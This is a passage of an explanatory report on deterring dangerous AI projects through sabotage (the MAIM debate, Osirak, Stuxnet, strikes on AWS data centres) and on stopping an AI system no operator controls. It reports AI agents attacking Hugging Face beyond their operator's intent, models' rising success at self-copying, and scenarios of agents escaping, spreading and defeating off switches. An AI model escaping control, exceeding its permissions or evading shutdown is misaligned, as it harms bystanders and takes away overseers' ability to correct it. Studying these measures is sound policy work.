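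Their argument starts with a country that is close to building superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. The country may be able to dominate every rival if it keeps control of the system, and everyone is in danger if it loses control. Other powers therefore have reason to wreck the project before it succeeds, and a government that expects this has reason not to race. The possible attacks escalate from spying and quiet interference with training runs to open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centres and power supplies, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

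In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney separates a prediction from a recommendation. He predicts that states will sabotage each other's most advanced projects, or threaten to, and that this will hold development back. The recommendation is that states make this standoff more stable, on the grounds that it is the safest available way to reach superintelligence. Someone can think the prediction is likely to come true and still think the recommendation is a mistake.

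Under the proposal, rivals would make the standoff more stable by discussing which activities would provoke an attack, letting each other verify what their data centres are doing, and building those data centres away from cities. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) liken MAIM more to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme than to the Cold War, because the attack comes before the danger and isn't retaliation for an earlier attack.

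### Detection and attribution

A state must know that a dangerous AI project exists before it can sabotage or strike it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that spies and satellites will mostly see chips and data centres, while a better algorithm may leave no visible trace. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, although their agencies had watched Chinese AI for years. Conversely, if China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, American analysts might mistake this for a sprint to superintelligence and recommend sabotage. A spy who can monitor a rival's project can usually steal from it too, so the rival has good reason to treat monitoring as theft.

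Hendrycks and Khoja reply that security at most AI laboratories is lax, so foreign governments can see a good deal. They also cite projections that fully automated AI research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react. In the longer run, they want inspections to replace some of the spying. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that this plan is circular. States would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but the threat requires a limit they can monitor, and they can't monitor it without inspections. They could instead threaten something else the rival values, but MIRI considers this unprecedented and expects the rival would resist it as blackmail.

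A foreign government can examine a model already in public use by opening an account and testing it, much as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. It cannot do this with a model that a company runs only for its own staff.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford criticises the analogy with nuclear deterrence, and he and Delaney object that sabotage is harder to attribute than a missile attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that attribution isn't necessary, because a developer that expects its project to be sabotaged has reason to hold back, whoever is responsible. This is right if the aim is denial, but not if it is compellence. A government that doesn't know who sabotaged its servers can't tell whose demands to meet, and it may retaliate against the wrong country.

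Before attacking a deployed system, a state also has to identify whose system is causing the harm. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face partly through other companies' systems. A state that traced such an attack to the last machine in the chain and destroyed that machine would harm a bystander, possibly in a third country, and leave the model running.

### Drawing the line

Hendrycks and Khoja would set the threshold for an attack at an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AIs design the next generation of AI without human researchers. MIRI objects that this is about as late as anyone could react. It also expects "salami slicing", in which a developer hands over its research to AI in such small steps that no single step justifies an attack. A finished model can also gain abilities when someone connects it to better tools.

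Mazarr is a strategist at RAND, an American research organisation that works largely for the government. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others. On that view, there would never be a moment when an attack was obviously justified. He concedes that a single, profound threshold would change his assessment.

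Hendrycks and Khoja argue that vague lines can still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threat by taking down the power grid. In a similar example from Delaney, nobody has specified exactly what a Russian jet would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but the uncertainty still restrains Russia.

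These examples are of limited help because everyone can see a blackout or a jet over Estonia, and only the response is uncertain. Outsiders may not even learn that a laboratory has given its models another 5% of its research work. MIRI would therefore draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. That is easier to monitor, but it would also delay useful AI, and it brings MIRI's position close to the treaty its co-founder proposed.

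### Whether an attack would succeed

Sabotaging a training run may delay the developer by only a few weeks. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and save copies regularly, so they can return to the last good one. MIRI doubts that a cyberweapon could destroy most of a rival's chips, since different organisations own different kinds of hardware and can switch off the power once they notice the attack. Missiles would have to hit many sites, and Mazarr thinks neither the United States nor China could strike hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

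Hendrycks and Khoja think AI development is easy to disrupt because the most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings too large and too hot to put underground easily, and because the supply chains for that hardware are fragile enough for a powerful state to block for months or years. An attacker could feasibly delay a single training project, which may depend on a few enormous sites, but probably couldn't end a country's ability to build similar systems, because its whole AI industry may occupy hundreds of sites.

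In the war games that MIRI's essay describes, the American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed development but never stopped it. Hendrycks and Khoja would still consider this useful, because a rival that has to protect itself from sabotage has fewer resources for research, and one that ignores repeated warnings reveals how determined it is.

Delaney puts numbers on the argument, taking China as the saboteur. He thinks there is a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States builds superintelligence alone. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China will delay American development by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down:

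0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

He therefore estimates about a one-in-four chance that these threats or attacks delay AI development by at least six months. The result is sensitive to small disagreements, falling to 15% if each estimate is ten points lower and rising to 39% if each is ten points higher.

### Retaliation and escalation

Mazarr warns of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other's laboratories with growing paranoia and fears being attacked first. MIRI adds that denial is usually less provocative than punishment, but that a state will be tempted to threaten more than data centres if it finds that sabotage only delays its rival. Delaney notes that data centres also support the wider economy and the armed forces. A strike that the attacker meant to limit to one AI project could therefore look like the start of a general war.

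Even a small chance of war can outweigh the benefit of a strike. In a hypothetical case, a strike would prevent $200 billion of expected harm but has a 2% chance of starting a war that costs $20 trillion. The expected cost of the war is $400 billion, twice the harm the strike would prevent. The strike would break even at a 1% chance of war, and no government can predict a rival's reaction precisely enough to tell 1% from 2%.

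Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. A ladder of limited steps, with talks along the way, at least gives both sides chances to stop. This is a good defence of the prediction but a less convincing one of the recommendation, because preparing and announcing plans to attack data centres makes such attacks easier to order.

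RAND researchers have proposed ways to make attacks less tempting. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each hides, disperses and hardens its own infrastructure so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to discourage an attack.

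In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) suggest that other countries might not attack American AI projects if they believed that the United States would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They admit that this is hard to promise credibly. A penalty for breaking the promise may seem large today but trivial once AI has made the country vastly richer, and a later president may have different goals.

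MAIM works better if data centres stay remote and exposed, whereas the RAND plans work better if the centres are dispersed and hard to destroy. Hardening data centres probably makes war less likely, but it would also make it much harder for anyone outside the country to stop a system that really had become dangerous.

### A model already in use

Both proposals mainly target development. During training, a leading model exists in a few places and needs an enormous number of chips for months, so destroying the site can at least interrupt the work. After training, the developer can copy the weights to every data centre that serves its customers, so the training site no longer matters much.

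Suppose a company runs a dangerous model in 40 data centres, and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all 40 is 13%, and on average two survive. Running one copy takes only a couple of servers, so a single surviving site can keep the model in operation. The attacker would also have to find any backup copies, which need no chips.

A strike can still reduce how much the model does. Destroying most of the chips removes most of the danger if it comes from thousands of agents working at once, but destroying 39 of 40 sites may change nothing if one group is using a single copy to design a weapon. If the weights are already public, bombing the original developer mainly punishes that developer, because others can still run the model.

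Threatening a strike may therefore be more useful than carrying it out. The state sheltering the developer can order a shutdown, search for copies and arrest people who hide them, which a strike cannot do. But the state will only cooperate if it believes that doing so will prevent an attack. After a strike, it has less reason to help and more reason to protect whatever survived.

### Osirak and the dispute over what it achieved

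Attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest precedent with a long record. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps used a dataset of all known nuclear programmes from 1941 to 2000 and found that states were more likely to attack a programme, or seriously consider it, if they had already fought the country running it, if that country was highly autocratic, or if its foreign policy interests differed sharply from their own. By analogy, a state would be more likely to bomb an enemy's AI system than an equally dangerous one in a friendly country. In a later article, Kreps and Fuhrmann found that some attacks delayed the programme and others made little difference.

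The most disputed case is Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 7 June 1981, before it had started operating, and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concludes from new Iraqi sources that the raid set off a secret nuclear weapons programme that had not existed before. The raid also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route, but ten years later, despite great inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to make nuclear weapons.

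Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq never got the bomb. Amos Yadlin, one of the pilots and later Israel's head of military intelligence, wrote in 2012 that Iraq had never fully resumed its programme. Dick Cheney, US defence secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the Israeli air force commander for making the Americans' job in that war much easier. Without the raid, Iraq might have had a working reactor, and perhaps plutonium from it, when it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

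Yadlin's claim is hard to reconcile with how much Iraq built in secret during the 1980s. The Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme, and Israel could not have counted on either in 1981. After the raid, the work moved from Osirak, where international inspectors and French technicians would have been present, to places that no inspector visited. An AI developer could respond the same way by moving its model from a well-known cloud company to unmarked buildings.

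Israel had more success with its 2007 attack on a reactor in Syria. Syria had built the reactor in secret with North Korean help, and does not appear to have tried again. A strike works best when the target is at one site and can't be replaced, which is rarely true of a deployed model.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It changed the speed of the centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, until some broke, while showing the operators normal readings.

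MIRI cites an estimate that Stuxnet affected only about 1,000 of the 9,000 centrifuges it could have (11%). The worm probably delayed Iran somewhat and considerably reduced its confidence in its equipment, but Iran replaced the centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

Stuxnet also spread well beyond Natanz. By late September 2010, the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 40% of them outside Iran. Stuxnet checked for a specific arrangement of industrial equipment before doing any damage, so most owners of infected computers only had to remove it. It would be harder to design a worm that damages only a dangerous AI model, because that model may run on the same chips and software as thousands of harmless ones.

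### Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. The United States joined on 22 June and dropped its heaviest bunker-busting bombs on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz. The fighting lasted 12 days and killed about 30 people in Israel and, by the Iranian government's count, more than 1,000 in Iran.

Estimates of the delay differed widely, even within the Pentagon. An early assessment by its Defense Intelligence Agency, which leaked within days, put it at a few months. On 2 July, the Pentagon's spokesman said one to two years. President Trump insisted that the strikes had "obliterated" the sites. The delay was uncertain partly because international inspectors could no longer verify the location of Iran's stockpile of about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. The strikes had wrecked much of the equipment, but they had also ended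 the access inspectors needed to determine what was left.

At the end of February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The first strikes had plainly not settled the dispute, though the second war doesn't prove that they had failed, because it had wider aims. In July, Iran accused the United States of bombing the site of its unfinished Darkhovin nuclear power plant, according to Daily Pakistan's *Amazon Web Services' Cloud Infrastructure in Bahrain comes under Iranian Strikes* (2026).

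### The attacks on data centres in the Gulf

Iran's retaliation in the second war included drone strikes on 1 March 2026 that damaged three commercial data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) reports that drones directly hit two in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and that another landed near the third, in Bahrain. An industry body quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers.

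AWS divides each region into zones, which are separate data centres with their own power and cooling, so that the rest can take over if one fails. The strikes knocked out two of the UAE region's three zones, and water from fire-suppression systems added to the damage in some places. About 60 AWS services went down in the area that day, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. According to Tom's Hardware, the businesses that reported disruption included the ride-hailing and delivery app Careem, the payment firms Hubpay and Alaan, and three large banks, Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank. AWS later said that some customers had lost data permanently, according to CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss*.

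Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they targeted the Bahrain site because AWS ran US military work there. AWS declined to comment. A US Air Force contractor said more sensitive government work stays in US facilities, although the strikes may have affected some contractors' data. If he is right, the attack harmed Gulf banking more than the US military.

Drone attacks disrupted AWS in Bahrain again later that month (Arab News' *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks*, 24 March 2026). In July, Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main site there with cruise missiles (TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026), and Iranian media called this retaliation for Darkhovin. Bahrain did not immediately confirm the claim. But in mid-September, AWS still could not restore its Bahrain facility or one of the UAE zones (Hindustan Times' *Amazon's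 AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*, 2026).

Iran's drone attacks on data centres weren't meant to stop an AI model, so they are better evidence of the damage a strike causes than of whether it can stop a deployment. A few drones can evidently put a large data centre out of use for half a year. However, AWS told its customers to move their work to other regions, and a company with copies of a model elsewhere could do so quickly. A bank that has to keep its records in the country has fewer alternatives. A strike on a shared data centre may therefore disrupt local businesses for longer than it disrupts the AI service it was meant to stop.

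### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Nuclear and AI programmes both depend on scarce equipment that only a few companies can make, much of it housed in large buildings visible to satellites. Attacking either kind of programme mostly delays it, and gives the target a reason to hide whatever it builds next.

The comparison with nuclear programs is weakest because AI models can be copied. Iran could move its 440 kg of enriched uranium in ordinary vehicles, but it could not duplicate it. The weights of even a very large model fit on a portable drive, and every copy is as good as the original. Destroying nine out of ten copies of a model may therefore achieve nothing, whereas destroying the same share of a uranium stockpile achieves a great deal. Models are also easier to disperse, since a cloud company can start one in another country the same day, while moving an enrichment plant takes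 years.

A country needs years to build a nuclear bomb, so there is usually time to plan a raid, and a one-year delay is valuable. But a deployed AI model can do harm within days, and no air force could have responded in time to the break-in at Hugging Face. If a competitor is only months behind, setting one developer back by a year may delay the capability by only those few months.

A strike on a data centre that civilians also use would disrupt services they depend on, such as banking and health care. The strike on Osirak did not have this effect, because the reactor was unfinished. Even if the law on the use of force permits an attack on such a data centre, the attacker faces a severe practical difficulty. A week's warning could give hospitals and banks time to move their data and staff time to leave, but it would also give the operator more than enough time to copy the weights elsewhere.

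## Stopping an AI system that no operator controls

An order, a sanction or a threatened airstrike only works if someone can comply by stopping the AI system. If copies of the system were running on many machines without the owners' knowledge, and nobody was directing them, no one could do that. The developer might want to help but be unable to reach the copies. Each owner could switch off their own machine if they knew a copy was on it, but not the rest.

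### How far this is hypothetical

Nobody has publicly confirmed a case of an AI system that no operator controls. OpenAI's agents came fairly close when they attacked Hugging Face, but OpenAI could still shut their model down.

The February 2026 International AI Safety Report, written by around 100 experts and backed by some 30 governments, uses "loss of control" only for cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The experts judged that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities needed for loss of control, but not at a level that would make it possible. They disagreed widely about how likely it was. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that the best models' success rate on its simplified tests of self-copying had risen from 5% to 60% in two years, though it thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

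Both assessments came out before the incidents of summer 2026. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months. Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* also quotes sceptics, including Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, who said OpenAI's agents had done what their training rewarded, in a test environment with very lax security. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, complains that news media treat the industry's disaster scenarios as evidence that the disaster is coming. He is right that a scenario isn't evidence, but governments can reasonably plan for a disaster they think improbable.

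Ordinary malware can persist after its operators lose interest in it. The Conficker worm infected millions of computers from late 2008. An industry group blocked the web addresses it used to receive instructions, and its makers largely left it alone, but it was still on hundreds of thousands of machines ten years later. It did little harm in that state. An AI system might not need instructions, so cutting it off from its makers would achieve less. However, the largest models need more than a dozen data-centre chips per copy, which limits where they can run.

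### Cutting the power to known machines

If authorities know which machines the system is on, they can try to cut the electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, October 2026) concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do this both quickly and lawfully. It argues that a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. Officials would first have to find that hardware. Cutting its grid connection might not stop the system, because data centres that lost theirs in two recent events kept running on backup power. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would realistically have to go through the courts.

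Colgan and colleagues also criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it.

### A nuclear explosion at high altitude

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers a much worse case, in which the system has spread around the world or soon will, and probably threatens humanity and the US government. Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, examined three measures that the United States might be able to take alone, at short notice and with global reach, and found none reliable.

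The most violent option is to explode nuclear warheads high above the Earth. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. At its full strength of 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would induce about 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, enough to destroy small components connected to it. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* cites the precedent of Starfish Prime, a 1962 American test that exploded a 1.45-megaton bomb 250 miles above the Pacific. The test knocked out streetlights in Hawaii, some 900 miles away.

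The pulse from one explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but only about 100,000 of them would get over three quarters of its full strength. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The military would also have to space out the explosions, because the atmosphere takes time to recover after each one.

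Much of the system's hardware might survive an electromagnetic pulse. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may offer similar protection. Long wires pick up more energy than short ones, so the pulse could spare many servers and still wreck the power grid. The servers would then lose their main power supply, but so would hospitals, water pumps and the people trying to fight the system. The only way to find out what would survive is to set off a real pulse.

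Other nuclear powers would see American warheads disabling their infrastructure and might conclude that a nuclear war had begun. Vermeer therefore thinks the pulse may not be a viable option. He adds that if authorities know where the system's machines are, cutting power to those machines would probably do less damage and carry less risk of retaliation.

### Shutting down the internet

A global internet shutdown would aim to stop the system from spreading further and keep its copies from coordinating. The existing copies would remain, and people would have to organise their removal without the internet.

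Vermeer describes three ways to attempt an internet shutdown. The first uses routing, the process by which networks exchange information about where to send traffic. If all the large backbone networks withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But many of those networks are outside the United States, and monitoring systems might automatically reverse the change.

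The domain name system, the internet's address directory, is easier for the US government to reach. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers. Nine of these organisations are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Shutting down the root servers would have little immediate effect because other computers keep copies of the directory, but after a day most lookups would probably fail. The directory exists mainly for people's convenience, so losing it might affect them more than it would a capable AI system.

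The third way is to disconnect equipment. More than 1,000 exchange points link networks to one another, and undersea cables carry over 99% of traffic between continents. Vermeer thinks closing the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables would disrupt most traffic. Closing all of them would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and the agreement of almost every government, and private links and satellites would still carry some data.

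### What a global shutdown would cost

Governments have often shut down the internet in their own countries, and economists have estimated the cost. The OECd estimated that Egypt's five-day shutdown in 2011 cost at least $90 million, not counting losses in areas such as tourism and online shopping. In 2016, Deloitte estimated that a highly connected country would lose $23.6 million a day for every 10 million people. At that rate, the United States, with about 340 million people, would lose roughly $800 million a day. The same rate applied to everyone on Earth gives $19 billion a day, or about $135 billion for a week.

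That total is almost certainly much too low. During a national shutdown, foreign banks, cloud companies and suppliers keep working, and the government usually keeps some connections for itself. Egypt left one provider, which served the stock exchange, online for most of its shutdown. A global shutdown would leave no working economy outside to help.

Both estimates also predate much of today's dependence on cloud computing. In July 2022, a fault at the telecoms company Rogers stopped debit payments across Canada and prevented some people from calling emergency services. Two years later, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals even though the internet was still working. One insurer estimated the direct loss to the largest American companies at $5.4 billion.

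The cost would also rise faster than the number of days. A shop can get through a day without deliveries by selling its stock, but after a week the shelves may be empty. Engineers would have to restart power, payment and transport systems without the connections they normally use to coordinate. A figure in dollars per day leaves out the people who would die when medicine or clean water ran out.

### Sending AI tools after the system

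Vermeer's remaining option is to release specialised software against the system. One version, which he calls "digital vermin", would copy itself onto the same machines and take computing power away from the AI. The other, a "hunter/killer AI", would find the system's copies and delete them. This is the only one of his options that could remove the system while leaving the world's infrastructure largely intact.

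Neither tool exists. Either would need to break into computers without the owners' permission and keep up with an adversary that adapts. Digital vermin would also, by design, slow down innocent people's computers. A built-in off switch would let people remove the vermin afterwards, but the AI might find the switch and use it.

A hunter/killer AI raises a harder problem, because it may need as much independence as the system it is chasing. Restrictions tight enough to keep it under control may cause it to lose, but without them it may become a second uncontrolled system. Its main advantage is that governments could give it whole data centres, while its target would have only the computing power it could take.

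In August 2003, someone tried a crude version of this idea by releasing a worm called Welchia. It spread to computers infected with another worm, Blaster, deleted Blaster and installed Microsoft's fix for the flaw that both worms used. Welchia's code was simple and its purpose was harmless, but it produced so much traffic that it disrupted networks, including the one Air Canada used for check-in. Its author probably didn't intend this damage.

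Police have had better results with narrower tools. In January 2025, the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed the PlugX malware from about 4,200 American computers with court approval. This was possible because French investigators had gained access to the server that controlled the malware, and the malware had a built-in command to delete itself. An AI system that nobody controls would probably have neither a control server that investigators could access nor a self-delete command.

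### The Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of Robot Insurgency, a two-hour exercise testing how American officials might respond to an AI system that no operator controls. RAND researchers began running the exercise in spring 2025. Participants played senior members of the National Security Council and had to advise the president. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government principals or staff, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

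In the first turn, a cyberattack hits autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players' advice depended on the suspected attacker. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move forces to deter or pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was an AI system outside anyone's control, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks.

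They also looked for measures that would make sense in every case. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

In the second turn, set a week later, players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through digital systems worldwide and have begun taking over factories. The agents don't communicate, and their goals are unknown. In all four runs, players now called for international cooperation, including with China, and wanted to counterattack. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic-pulse weapons. They also wanted backups for finance, food and health care, and in one run they asked for a secure means of communication because the agents had probably compromised the phone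 network.

Players disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might need to destroy dangerous machines, and others feared this would wreck equipment the country needed to recover. Many doubted that the government could respond effectively once the agents had spread so far.

The exercise gives some evidence of what experienced officials would ask for first, but it cannot show how likely such an attack is or whether any of the players' ideas would work. The researchers wrote the scenario to explore loss of control, and the players had two hours and no detailed plans to choose from.

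### Why attribution decided the response

The players needed to know who was responsible because the best response to one culprit would ruin the response to another. If the United States sent forces towards Taiwan, China would be very unlikely to share information about its compromised networks. Telling China which American systems were vulnerable would help an enemy if China turned out to be the attacker.

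Identifying an uncontrolled AI system is especially difficult. Investigators may trace an attack to a particular model and still not know whether anyone is directing it. To conclude that no one is, they have to rule out every government or criminal group that might be responsible. A government that launched the attack could falsely claim that its AI agents had escaped, and a government whose agents really had escaped might not be believed.

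Players in the exercise were told the source of the attack after a week. Real investigators might take longer or never be sure. After Hugging Face announced a break-in, OpenAI took four days to connect it to OpenAI's own agents, even though OpenAI had the logs and there was no threat of war. Players also struggled to identify the attacker quickly enough in seven later games from RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, in which China exploited Americans' distrust of AI before attacking AI infrastructure.

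The players in the Robot Insurgency exercise wanted a team that could quickly analyse unfamiliar AI models, probably with help from AI companies. They also wanted a private channel to the Chinese government, set up before any crisis. Each side could use it to tell the other that an attack was an accident before the other acted, although the channel couldn't prove that this was true.

### Matching containment to the incident

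The most detailed plan for choosing among these measures is the framework in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, May 2026). It starts from the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, which covers cases where regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Governments need a plan for responding to the first kind of case, but they have to prevent the second because no response will help.

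He then separates adversarial incidents, in which an AI system deliberately undermines human control, from accidental ones. In an accident, many trading or logistics agents could react to one another too quickly for people to intervene, even though none of them is trying to escape. The table shows his proposals for each type of incident at three levels of severity.

| Class | Adversarial incident | Accidental incident |
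|---|---|---|
| 0: affects one facility at most | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, defensive AI | Automatic off switches, isolated test environments, human approval of decisions |
| 1: serious restrictions on infrastructure | Cutting networks and computing power, with international coordination | Emergency shutdown orders, splitting up national networks, emergency controls on computing power |
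| 2: widespread infrastructure shutdown | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic damage | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cutting links between their infrastructure |

For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges already halt trading this way when prices fall too fast. Against an adversary, he wants officials to authorise each step and keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. He considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for Class 2 measures, because these could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so a false alarm could itself be a catastrophe.

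If copies of a system survive containment, the incident may resume when authorities restore the networks, so the framework requires them to neutralise the threat before lifting any restrictions. After an accident, they may only need to disable whatever let the agents coordinate. An adversarial system could lie dormant, and officials might have to choose between restoring the networks without being sure it is safe and continuing a shutdown that harms more people every day. Gruetzemacher would use hunter/killer tools mainly at this stage, because they act too slowly to stop an incident in progress.

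He suggests that officials move up a class when the damage from the incident exceeds roughly what the stronger measures would cause. This could make them act too late, because the damage they expect matters more than the damage so far. Suppose total damage is $1 billion after the first day and doubles daily, and a network shutdown would cost $500 billion. Damage passes that figure on day 10, and another $512 billion follows the next day. Officials who expected the doubling to continue should have acted much earlier. If they expected the damage to level off at $20 billion, they shouldn't shut down the networks at all.

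Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework also leaves out how to detect an incident and verify what kind it is, and includes little on coordination between countries. Officials would need to settle these questions before using the table. The players in RAND's exercise got stuck on them too.

His suggestions for preparation are easier to act on because they don't depend on identifying the attacker. He proposes that robots stop working unless human-controlled equipment regularly renews their authorisation, much like the licensed chips described earlier. He would also give every large power plant a physical shutdown control that nobody can override remotely, and have governments plan how to feed people if digital supply chains fail. The food plans would also save lives after an ordinary cyberattack or a false alarm, and leaders would be more willing to order a shutdown if they knew people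 would still have food.

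## Who is blamed for the harm and for the shutdown

Some people are likely to blame officials for the damage caused by shutting down an AI system, and may also blame them for any harm it does if they leave it running. Either way, the blame may not fall on whoever caused the harm.

### Two sets of victims

Suppose criminals jailbreak a chatbot and use it to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The criminals caused the death, and the developer contributed to it if better safeguards would have stopped them. A court would ask more narrowly whether the developer broke a legal duty and whether the patient's family can sue over it. The public might instead blame the hospital manager who put off buying backups.

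A regulator then orders the chatbot offline. A clinic in another city had been using it to pick out urgent test results, and a second patient dies because nobody reads hers in time. People could blame the death on the regulator, on the developer whose flawed chatbot prompted the order, or on the clinic for having no fallback. The halt may have saved ten other people, but they won't defend the regulator because they don't know it.

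A shutdown can disrupt even AI safety work. The Fable 5 order cut off the UK's AI Security Institute while it was evaluating the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

### Harm by action and harm by omission

People tend to judge someone who causes harm by acting more harshly than someone who lets the same harm happen. Psychologists call this omission bias. *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991) describes the classic experiment, in which 57 students read about John, a tennis player who hopes his opponent, Ivan, will eat a salad dressing that makes him ill. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In another, Ivan orders it himself and John says nothing. In both, Ivan gets ill, as John hoped. The students rated John's morality in each ending from 0 to −100, and often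 rated him less immoral when he kept quiet. Those who did so also tended to think his silence had not caused the illness.

Each student saw all the endings side by side, so the comparison might have produced the difference. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the experiment with 313 Americans recruited online, who each read only one ending per story. Those who read about a harmful action still rated it as more immoral than others rated the harmful omission, by a little under half a standard deviation. With that gap, there is about a 63% chance that a random person from the action group would give a harsher rating than a random person from the omission group, so omission bias is a tendency with many exceptions.

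*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021) pooled 21 samples and found an average effect of similar size. The confidence interval was wide (0.14 to 0.77 standard deviations), and there were some signs that journals had favoured positive results. The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for people's own decisions.

Ordering a halt is an action and leaving the model running is an omission, so these results suggest that an official will attract less blame for waiting. The comparison is loose, though, because John wants to hurt Ivan, whereas an official who waits usually hopes that nothing will happen. An early poster of the pooled analysis, *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality* by Yeung, Yay and Feldman, also suggests that the bias may weaken when the person deciding has a high responsibility for the potential victim. If so, giving one official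 legal responsibility for stopping dangerous models would make it harder for that official to excuse waiting.

*The omission strategy* argues that people choose omissions partly because they expect others to condemn omissions less. In its experiments, participants could take another person's money either by acting or by failing to act, and they chose omission more often when a third party could punish them. An official under similar scrutiny might ask for another round of tests, which postpones the decision on a shutdown without looking like a refusal to act.

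### The person nearest the machine

When an automated system fails, blame often falls on the human closest to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article. She meant that a human operator takes the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, leaving control to pilots with little practice at flying manually at that height. Much of the public discussion was still about the pilots' mistakes.

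An Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never identified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking. The safety driver was watching a programme on her phone. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had clearly neglected her job, but Uber had designed a system that depended on one person staying alert while doing monotonous work.

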